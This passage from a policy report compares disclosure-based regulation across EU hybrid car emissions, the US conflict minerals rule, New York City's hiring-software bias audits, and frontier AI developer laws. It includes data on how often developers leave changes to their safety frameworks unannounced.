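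A committee of member-state representatives is due to vote on the freeze on 8 December, according to LeRaffl, and member states and the European Parliament can still object. If it passes, it will apply retroactively from 29 November. From 2030, the Commission plans to update the electric share regularly using real driving data (Business Quarter, *EU proposes delay to hybrid emissions changes*, 2026).

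Parliament's environment committee wants stricter conditions. Leroy (2026) reports in *Industrie automobile* that on 4 November it backed a freeze only for cars made in Europe with an electric range of at least 120 km. These cars would also have to reduce their engine power if the owner hadn't plugged them in during the previous 750 km. This would give drivers a reason to charge and make manufacturers partly responsible for whether they do. The committee included the freeze in a wider revision of the CO2 targets that would lower the required reduction for 2035 from 100% to 87.5%. In *Antes de llegar a 2035, el coche de combustión tiene otra cita*, Durán (2026) expects a further vote in Parliament in December.

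A separate correction mechanism would use meter readings to adjust manufacturers' targets. In June 2026, Díaz and colleagues listed the Commission's method for this as still to come. They propose lowering a manufacturer's target in proportion to any growth in its gap. For example, if the gap grew from 18% to 21%, a target of 93.6 grams would fall to about 91.3. Manufacturers could keep their initial gap but would gain nothing by widening it. Díaz and colleagues think the mechanism could start in 2027, although current law provides for no adjustment before 2030. The committee's text would also allow regulators to correct manufacturers' averages retrospectively, but only after the freeze ends.

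## Conflict minerals disclosure in the United States

An American law on minerals from central Africa requires companies to investigate where their minerals came from and publish what they find. It sets no target for the outcome, whereas European carmakers must meet a CO2 target, even if officials measure it poorly. Congress hoped the law would reduce the money reaching armed groups in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). Many companies now investigate their suppliers, but violence in the region has not fallen. The law also set off a boycott, and many Congolese miners lost their livelihoods as a result.

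### What section 1502 requires

The law is section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform that Congress passed in July 2010. It covers gold and three metals known as the 3Ts: tin, tantalum and tungsten. Manufacturers use tin in solder, tantalum in phone and computer components, and tungsten in cutting tools. In eastern Congo, people dig for these minerals at thousands of small "artisanal" mines. Armed groups and some units of the Congolese army raise money by taxing the miners or charging them for access.

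The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, wrote the detailed rule in 2012, and companies first filed reports in 2014. The Act also required the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to review the results. According to GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), the last of these reviews, the SEC believed Congress wanted to bring peace and security to the DRC by reducing armed groups' income. Congress also wanted to raise public awareness and make companies examine their supply chains. One of the law's sponsors hoped it would help consumers and investors make better-informed decisions.

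A company first determines whether any of the four minerals are needed for products it makes or has made. If so, it must conduct a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry", usually by sending its suppliers a standard questionnaire. If the inquiry gives it reason to believe the minerals came from the DRC or one of its nine neighbours, and not from scrap, it must carry out due diligence, a fuller investigation of who handled the minerals and whether armed groups benefited from them. If it still has reason to believe the minerals came from the region, it adds a conflict minerals report to its filing.

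Under the law, a company that discovers it has helped to fund the conflict only has to report it, as Kavanagh points out in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*. The law doesn't forbid companies to buy from a mine that an armed group controls.

### What companies report

In 2023, 1,017 companies filed disclosures, down from 1,321 in 2014. From a random sample of 100 of these filings, GAO estimated that 97% of companies had inquired into the origin of their minerals and 94% had carried out due diligence. Few companies learned much from these efforts, however.

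| Where companies said their minerals came from, 2023 | After the first inquiry | After due diligence |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly the DRC or a neighbour | 47% | 33% |
| Somewhere else | 15% | 0% |
| Scrap or recycled material | 1% | 0% |
| Could not tell | 33% | 62% |
| No clear answer | about 4% | 5% |

Closer investigation seems to have left many companies less certain. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2021) put the share that still couldn't tell after due diligence at 44% in 2020. The share was 53% in 2022. Each figure has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, but the increase from 44% to 62% is probably too large to be chance.

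A company may have about 1,000 suppliers, many of them several steps away from the mine. Of the companies that surveyed their suppliers, 42% did not hear back from every supplier, and 43% of all companies complained of incomplete or inaccurate answers. Smelters often know the minerals' country of origin but treat it as a trade secret.

Smelters are nevertheless the best place to check, because relatively few of them process these minerals worldwide. A company can ask which smelters it depends on and whether an independent auditor has approved them, instead of tracing ore through 1,000 suppliers. By 2023 an estimated 79% of filing companies used data from a smelter audit programme, and one company had dropped every smelter that did not conform to the main programme's standards. Other schemes work closer to the mine, where staff seal minerals from approved sites in tagged bags. One organisation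 running such a scheme recorded 1,613 alleged incidents in a single year, 159 of them highly serious.

Industry representatives told GAO that the rule had encouraged this work. But some smelters have since left the audit programmes, arguing that many of their direct customers do not have to file.

### Does anyone use the information?

A disclosure rule can change something only if readers can tell companies apart by their disclosures and then respond in a way that serves the rule's aim. The same is true of the recent disclosure laws for AI developers.

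The conflict minerals filings give the public little to compare. Of the sampled companies that carried out due diligence in 2023, only 15% could say whether their minerals had benefited armed groups, and all of those said they had not. Jeff Schwartz, a law professor at the University of Utah, argued in 2016 that the filings contained too little information for the law to work as intended. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) quotes his argument in a letter urging President Trump to end the rule.

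Business customers make more use of the information. An industry representative told GAO that companies keep reporting because of market pressure and fear of losing business, and the largest buyers can make their suppliers cooperate. In practice, the rule therefore works more by making managers look at their own suppliers, much as a management-based rule would, than by informing the public.

But the managers' response did not necessarily help the Congo. *More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) notes that the DRC supplied a tiny fraction of the world's tin, tungsten and gold, and about 15% of its tantalum ore. Most companies could more easily buy elsewhere than prove that a Congolese mine was free of armed groups. In 2011 two industry coalitions, whose members included Apple, HP, Microsoft and Nokia, said they had stopped buying from smelters that couldn't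 show their minerals did not fund the conflict. The Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which had bought up to 80% of eastern Congo's tin, then stopped buying from the DRC.

All this happened about three years before any company had to file a report. In 2015 Rwanda's mining minister told Congress that the law had created an "Africa-free" market instead of a "conflict-free" one.

### Effects on violence

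Several statistical studies have tested whether violence rose more after July 2010 in the parts of eastern Congo that the law affected most than in the rest of the region. The researchers define the affected areas as the three provinces where Congo's president, Joseph Kabila, banned artisanal mining from September 2010 to March 2011, plus a few other territories where the US State Department had mapped mines in conflict zones. They control for factors such as mineral prices, rainfall and earlier violence.

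| Study | Period | Estimated change in affected territories |
|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim | 2004–2012 | Looting at least 143% more likely, and battles more likely where there was gold |
| Stoop and colleagues | 2004–2015 | With an average number of gold mines: battles +44%, looting +51%, violence against civilians +28% |
| GAO | 2004–2022 | With an average number of gold mines: any violent event +69%, battles +102% |

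Before the law, affected territories in Stoop and colleagues' data had a 12.7% chance of at least one battle in a given month. After it passed, every ten gold mines in a territory raised that chance by 1.2 percentage points. The average affected territory had about 47 gold mines, so its chance of a battle rose by about 5.6 points, to roughly 18%.

Gold matters because it is easy to smuggle, and most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, which the American rule doesn't cover. The boycott mainly hit tin, tantalum and tungsten, which are bulkier and harder to hide. Parker and Vadheim argue that an armed group that taxes a mine's output has reason to let people nearby keep working. When buyers disappeared, some groups fought over gold mines instead, and others robbed civilians.

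The evidence that the law failed to reduce violence is stronger than the evidence that the law increased it. The SEC objected that GAO's analysis could not establish causes, and GAO now describes only an association between the rule and the spread of violence. One complication is M23, a rebel group that captured the capital of North Kivu, one of the affected provinces, in 2012. A failed peace deal and ethnic grievances were major causes of its rebellion, and the law had little to do with it. But M23 doesn't easily explain why the increase in violence was concentrated around gold mines, as the theory of displacement predicts. GAO also found similar results when it left out the years after 2016, when violence rose across the east.

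The SEC also objected to what the studies measure. They measure changes from July 2010, so their results combine the effects of the company reports, the boycott and Kabila's mining ban. GAO treats the ban as a response to the Act, but some scholars believe the Congolese government had its own reasons, such as clearing artisanal miners off land it had promised to industrial companies. The studies are therefore better evidence about the combined effect of these events than about the effect of the company reports alone.

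GAO also compared eight of the DRC's neighbours with weighted averages of similar poor countries that the rule did not cover. It found no sign that the law had changed the level of violence in those neighbours.

Even a law that ended all trade in conflict minerals might not have brought peace. Experts told GAO that minerals help sustain the fighting but are not its main cause. Armed groups also have other sources of income. In 2022, for example, M23 was making an average of $27,000 a month by taxing pedestrians who carried goods through one border crossing into Uganda.

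### Who paid

Companies paid for the investigations. The House Financial Services Committee letter cites a 2015 estimate of $709 million and six million hours of staff time, which would average about $540,000 and 4,500 hours for each of the 1,321 companies that filed in 2014. Companies could reduce this cost by avoiding Congolese minerals, but doing so shifted much of the burden to people who had no part in making the rule.

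Artisanal mining supports up to 16% of the DRC's population, according to Stoop and colleagues. Official exports of the 3Ts fell sharply between 2010 and 2012. Smuggling could account for some of the drop, but satellite images show deforestation slowing around 3T mines and not around gold mines, which suggests that people were digging less. Chinese companies kept buying, but at a large discount. None of this evidence measures miners' incomes directly, but Stoop and colleagues report that researchers generally agree that miners and the businesses around them suffered. Even supporters of the law accepted this, though they thought the harm was necessary to weaken the armed groups.

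Children may have suffered most. In *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights*, Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016) estimated that, among children born before 2013, the law raised the probability of infant death by at least 143% in villages near the regulated mines, coincidentally the same figure as for looting. They also found some evidence that mothers used less health care and fewer goods for their infants, as would be expected if families had lost income. The study covers only the first years of the boycott, so the effect may have faded as some buyers returned.

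### The case for the law

Supporters of the law can point to improvements at 3T mines. In a 2017 cable, the State Department credited tracing schemes with reforms that reduced armed groups' presence there, though not at gold mines. In a 2020 study that GAO cites, households near such schemes reported less interference from undisciplined soldiers. A Belgian research institute found in 2023 that armed groups, soldiers or criminal networks interfered at 35% of artisanal 3T sites and 55% of gold sites. This difference fits the supporters' account, since the schemes cover gold much less well, but gold would probably attract more armed men anyway.

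These improvements have proved fragile. Global Witness, a campaign group that had lobbied for the law, reported in 2022 that the most widely used scheme was tagging minerals from unapproved mines as if they came from approved ones. Armed groups occupied some of the unapproved mines. UN investigators reported that checks on tin, tantalum and tungsten had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu by the end of 2023.

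Supporters also argue that the law was never properly tested. The original rule made companies identify products they had not found to be "DRC conflict free", but an appeals court ruled that this requirement violated their right to free speech. In April 2014, SEC staff announced that companies did not have to label their products, and needed an independent audit only if they chose to call a product conflict-free. None of the 100 companies in GAO's 2023 sample made that claim, and only seven of the 1,017 filers submitted an audit.

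In 2017 SEC staff went further and said they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that left due diligence out of their filings. The SEC's commissioners can still enforce the full rule, but some companies concluded that it would not be enforced. Industry representatives told GAO that this may be one reason fewer companies file, while SEC officials pointed to causes such as mergers.

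The court ruling and weak enforcement help explain why the filings are so uninformative, but they don't explain the early harm, because the boycott began when companies still expected the strictest version of the law. Tougher enforcement might have produced better reports, but it might also have driven more buyers away. Most companies kept investigating even after the staff stopped insisting on it, as the 94% figure for due diligence shows.

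One study, by Baik and colleagues, does link the rule to less conflict in the DRC and its neighbours. GAO set it aside because it has no data from before the Act passed and doesn't separate the DRC from the other countries. These gaps make it a poor guide to the effect of the whole law. But a comparison that starts after 2010 could still help show what the filings added once the boycott was under way, which the other studies can't show.

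### Attempts to end the rule

Section 1502 is still in force. A draft presidential order to suspend it leaked in 2017, but companies kept filing reports. Reports for 2025 were due by 1 June 2026, and Mondaq's *Conflict minerals disclosures due June 1 2026* describes the rules as being at a "practical standstill".

In January 2026 the House Financial Services Committee voted 30 to 24 for a bill to repeal the disclosure requirement, according to wtfvote.us' *To amend the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 to repeal certain disclosure* (2026). As of mid-June, the full House had not voted on it.

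On 2 June the committee's chairman, French Hill, and its vice chairman, Bill Huizenga, sent President Trump a letter asking him to act on his own authority. They argue first that the rule keeps American companies out of a region where Chinese firms already control much of the mining, and so undermines a minerals partnership that the United States and the DRC signed in December 2025. They also repeat the evidence of harm to Congolese civilians.

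The President can waive or revise the requirements if he decides that national security calls for it. To end them altogether, Dodd-Frank requires that armed groups no longer take part in and benefit from the mineral trade. Hill and Huizenga suggest that the 2025 peace agreement between the DRC and Rwanda and other recent developments may justify termination. But the GAO review they cite as evidence of the rule's failure also reports a 2023 survey that found armed groups at 29% of mines, so a waiver would be easier to defend than termination.

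## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have some of their hiring software tested for bias and to publish the results. Like the conflict minerals rule, it makes companies disclose a problem without requiring them to fix it. The law has produced few audits, and most of them had reassuring results. But each employer decides whether the law covers its software, so outsiders usually can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law.

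### What the law requires

The City Council passed the law in late 2021 to combat discrimination in hiring, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and has enforced them since 5 July 2023.

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar statistical techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. A typical example is a program that scores applications and suggests whom to interview. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice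 must explain how to request a different selection process if there is one, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

It is illegal to use the tool without an audit. But a hiring tool, unlike a new car model, needs no official approval, so nobody checks that it has been audited before the employer starts using it. The department does not approve auditors either, and there is no central register of audits.

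### The impact ratio

The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest rate of any group to get its impact ratio. If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women.

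American regulators have long used the same calculation. Under their "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method may be discriminating and deserves a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no such threshold. DCWP's question-and-answer document, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law requires no specific action whatever the audit finds, although other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer whose tool scores 0.6 can therefore publish that figure, keep using the tool and still comply with Local Law 144.

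The ratio also depends on how many people the tool passes. Suppose it passes 80 of 100 women and 90 of 100 men. The women's ratio is 0.89, which looks acceptable, but the tool rejects women twice as often as men.

In small groups, a single applicant can change the result. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rule therefore lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. They must still publish that group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio.

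Many tools give each applicant a score instead of selecting anyone. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores how scores are distributed on either side of the median. For example, 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men might score above the median, so the ratio of the two shares would be 1. But if the 20 highest scorers were all men and the employer interviewed only those 20, no woman would get an interview.

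### What the audit leaves out

The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability. But in the first American settlement over bias in algorithmic hiring, in 2023, a company whose software automatically rejected older applicants paid $365,000.

The audit also doesn't have to show that the tool identifies good workers. Software that chose applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1 in a large sample, but would be useless to the employer and unfair to the best candidates. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows, the former head of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), warns that tools not shown to predict job performance reject capable people on a large scale.

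Even for sex and race, the figures may be a poor guide to a particular employer's hiring. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether the auditor should examine the software alone or the whole hiring process. Employers may also rely on an audit that pools data from several users of the same product, provided they contributed their own data or have never used the tool. Suppose a large employer's tool selects 500 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men, while a small employer's version selects 10 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.93 in the pooled data but 0.2 at the small employer.

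### Why a missing audit doesn't prove a breach

In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and only 11 had posted both. Of the 267 employers that had openings in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

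These figures show how little the public can see, but not how many employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues identify seven possible reasons for finding nothing, several of which involve no violation.

| Why a search might find nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use such a tool | No |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Only if it is wrong |
| It doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
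| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It had an audit but withheld the results | Yes, if it still uses the tool |
| It sends notices by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, because the summary must be "clear and conspicuous" |

Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because nobody outside the company can tell compliance from a breach. The Food and Drug Administration has similar trouble working out which clinical trials must report results, but it can search a public register of trials, whereas New York has no list of employers that use hiring software.

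The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students searched only about four months after enforcement began, and more employers may have complied since.

The searches also tested whether applicants could use the information. The law was supposed to let people avoid biased tools, which would push employers towards fairer ones. But the students often ran out of time after clicking through 17 or more pages, and none of the audits they found explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Applicants also couldn't compare the software with human recruiters, who may be more biased, because employers don't have to publish recruiters' impact ratios.

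### Reasons to stay out of scope

Under the department's rule, a tool "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. The law therefore applies if an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each. It stops applying if all three get equal weight, unless the employer uses the score to overrule other conclusions.

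This could be good if it persuades employers to rely less on software. But outsiders can't see the weights, and a recruiter who officially gives the score a third of the weight may in practice interview whoever is at the top of the list. Wright and colleagues describe one employer that published an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool wasn't covered. When they had people ask employers directly, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

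Lawyers treat working out whether the law covers a company as an early step in compliance. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) advises companies to list all their hiring software and analyse with a lawyer how they weigh each tool's output. This is ordinary legal advice, and the firm also tells covered employers to get a proper audit. But the rule's wording lets a company change whether it is covered by changing how it describes its hiring process.

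### Reasons not to publish

An employer that accepts it is covered still has a reason to hide a bad result. A low impact ratio is evidence that a rejected applicant or a federal investigator would want, and publishing it gives no protection from a lawsuit. Wright and colleagues calculate that the city's fines come to at most $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day, and suggest that some lawyers may consider withholding an audit less risky than publishing it. A fine also requires someone to discover the breach, which is difficult if the employer has published nothing.

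The published results fit this explanation. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits the students found were below 0.8. But people in the auditing industry interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditing firms said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Another employer posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups but removed it before the students began searching.

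None of this proves that employers are hiding bad audits. The employer that removed its audit may have stopped using the tool in New York, and the auditors were relying on memory rather than a count. But if employers publish mainly good results, the public will think hiring software is fairer than it is.

Hendrix (2026) quotes Burrows's warning that weakening the federal law on disparate impact, which covers practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate, would remove one of the few legal incentives to check hiring software. Weakening the law might also make a bad audit safer to publish. But Schwartz & Perry's *Key New York Employment Law Changes Workers Need* explains that New York State has written its own disparate-impact rule into law. Once a worker there shows a disproportionate effect, the employer must justify the practice, so publishing a low ratio remains risky.

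### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" after state auditors examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The department had not used its own formal procedure for such reviews or asked the city's technology office for help.

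Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, give a fuller account of the findings. They work for DCI, a consultancy that sells bias audits. The 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether companies had posted the results properly. The department had taken the 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. It had therefore checked only employers that had at least tried to comply, and its review provided no information about those that had published nothing.

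The department relied on complaints about those employers and received few. The Comptroller's auditors tested the system by calling 311, the city's helpline, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer they were reporting. The department also asks people to name the tool in their complaint, which applicants may be unable to do if the employer never disclosed it.

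The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, of which the department accepted ten in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and record-keeping, help from the technology office, checks on whether companies renew their audits each year, and interviews and software demonstrations where appropriate. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found.

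In its defence, the department said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more. The first argument is weak, because an agency that waits for complaints, and loses most of them, would see little evidence however many employers broke the law. The second is more convincing. Vilda Vera Mayuga, who headed the department at the time, told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

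Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gave the department no authority to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the department could do so. The auditors are probably right, at least about reading published audits, since the department had already done that for 32 companies.

### Enforcement in 2026

The department has since become a more active regulator. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has made algorithmic decisions one of several early priorities. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale advises companies to list their hiring tools before the department contacts them. In a speech around the end of September, Levine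 outlined an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

More staff could fix the lost complaints and superficial reviews, but would not change who decides whether a tool is covered. In August 2026, DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still carried a notice that enforcement "will begin" on 5 July 2023.

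The New York City Council has also ordered a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees, in Local Law 25 of 2026 (*A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*).

Illinois, by contrast, has required employers since 1 January 2026 to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions, and has prohibited them from using it in a discriminatory way (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). An Illinois employer therefore can't satisfy the law just by disclosing that its tool discriminates.

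### What the law achieved

Local Law 144 created paying customers for bias audits, a service that had barely existed. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their company, Eticas, built to help employers comply. Some auditors go further than the city requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets out criteria for New York audits that also cover how a company governs its software and assesses its risks. Employers or software vendors normally pay for these audits, which gives auditors a reason to keep their clients happy.

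The law also spread a common measure. The impact ratio existed long before the law, but New York made companies publish it in a standard form, with the number of people behind each figure. Companies must also disclose where the data came from and how many applicants had an unknown sex or race, details that *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) treats as important for reading the results correctly. Researchers can build on this format. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, also calculates the ratio against the most-selected group.

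Some employers may also have changed their behaviour. One told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. The researchers think the law's most likely benefit is making employers consider whether they need such software. Whether this reduces discrimination depends on how people choose candidates without the software, and nobody has to audit those choices.

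In the law's defense, no city had required such audits before, the idea of a bias audit was undefined, and the council gave the job to an agency without the expertise or money to do it. The city also had little power over software vendors based elsewhere, so it put the duty on employers, who often can't see how a vendor's product works.

That excuses much of the confusion in the first years, but not every choice. A central archive of audits would have made it easy to see which companies had published audits and which had let them lapse. The idea was not new, since medical editors had required researchers to use public registers since 2005. A first attempt is also most useful if people can learn from it, but this law produces too little information to show whether discrimination has gone up or down.

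Wright and colleagues recommend such an archive and want the law to cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Employers would then gain no legal advantage by relying less on software, but the department could tell whether a tool was covered by looking at the product. They also suggest a minimum impact ratio, which would be easier to get around because an employer could raise its ratio by letting the software pass almost everyone and leaving the real selection to recruiters.

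## Disclosure laws for AI developers

New York City's hiring law applies to companies that use AI, while newer laws in California, New York State and the EU apply to companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. These laws require developers to disclose how they manage severe risks, and California and the EU also require them to describe their training data. The leading developers publish safety documents but often don't mention when they have weakened a commitment. California's law also leaves out many advanced models and some of the best-known AI incidents of 2026.

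### What each law requires

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. In the opening findings of *SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature wrote that it wanted to give the public more information and alert the government early to serious risks, without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also conceded that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care, which transparency alone can't guarantee.

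The main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained a frontier model and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a safety framework describing how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. The framework must cover ten topics, such as how the company decides that a model is dangerous and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The law doesn't set the danger level or prescribe the protection, so it is a management-based rule, like the one for American meat processors, plus a duty to publish the plan.

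When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models inside the company.

A large developer that breaks these rules, or its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Act's full text in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The penalty makes formerly voluntary promises legally binding, but each company writes its own promises, so it can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic information and report incidents, although the Act sets no fine for those that don't.

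New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, her office said it would require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

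The EU's AI Act covers all general-purpose models and sets stricter duties for those that pose "systemic risk". Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must keep a safety and security framework, review it at least once a year and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. According to a California State Senate press release on SB 53, developers disclose their plans privately under the EU system, while California's disclosures are less detailed but public.

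| Law | Main aim | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Show how developers manage catastrophic risk | Attorney General; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
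| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Make developers assess and reduce systemic risks | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, training-data summary | Help copyright holders and others enforce their rights | AI Office | The same |
| AB 2013 (California), training data | Not clearly specified; supporters cite data quality, privacy and copyright | No agency named | $2,500 per violation, under a general consumer law |

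The EU can fine a developer with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million, while California would have to prove hundreds of separate violations to impose a similar penalty.

Developers' internal use of their models can be risky. For example, a developer may let a model write code for its successor before anyone outside the company has seen either. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what information about internal use developers must disclose. They suggest asking developers how long models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They accept that some answers could reveal a company's strategy to competitors, and propose sharing those only with regulators or trusted third parties.

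### Changes that developers don't announce

A safety framework is useful to outsiders only if they can tell when its commitments change. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every retrievable public version of 12 developers' frameworks, along with whatever each company had published about its revisions. Seven of the companies had issued at least two versions, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, when it applied, who had to act, how firmly it bound them, what they had to disclose or what followed from a result.

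Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn of each change and its direction. The account identified some changes clearly but only hinted at others, for example by mentioning that safeguards had become "less prescriptive" without listing which ones. The strict measure in the table counts these hints as failures, while the lenient one counts only changes the company didn't mention at all.

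| Revision | Material changes | Not clearly identified (strict) | Not mentioned at all (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
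| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| All eight | 392 | 64% | 30% |

The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no account of its revisions.

Google DeepMind, for example, changed its definition of when a model is dangerously good at AI research. The old framework referred to a model "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" progress from 2020–2024 rates. Although the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, the new framework dropped the number and the dates and referred only to "historical rates".

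About three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies failed to identify 70% of these changes clearly, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment, so an outsider who relied on the companies' own accounts would get too favourable an impression. The frameworks didn't necessarily become weaker overall, because companies also added 173 new commitments. Counting these, there were about 250 improvements and 230 weakenings.

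The lenient figure of 30% is more reliable than the strict one of 64%. Zhu used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help classify the commitments, and only Zhu and various versions of Claude checked the results. When two other Claude models classified a sample, they agreed with Zhu in 94% of cases on whether a company had mentioned a change at all, but in only 76% when they also had to separate clear announcements from hints. Both figures also depend on how finely the text is divided. Counting by section instead of by commitment lowers the strict figure to 49% and the lenient one to 20%.

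The table also leaves out five revisions that would have scored zero because Anthropic published a redline of each, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Zhu examined one in full and found only five material changes, so including all five revisions might not have altered the total much. Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0.

Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The EU Code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. A company can satisfy either rule with a general explanation that omits many of the individual changes. Companies failed to clearly identify 60% of the changes in the three revisions they completed before SB 53 took effect, and 67% in the five since. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had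 no effect, but there is no sign of improvement yet.

Developers can also remove old versions, because SB 53 doesn't require them to keep superseded ones online. The changelog for Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document, describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so nobody outside the company can check the changelog against them.

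Zhu proposes that developers list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A redline would be enough and would take very little work, since any word processor can compare two documents. The AI Office could also do the comparison itself, because signatories already send it every version.

### Summaries of training data

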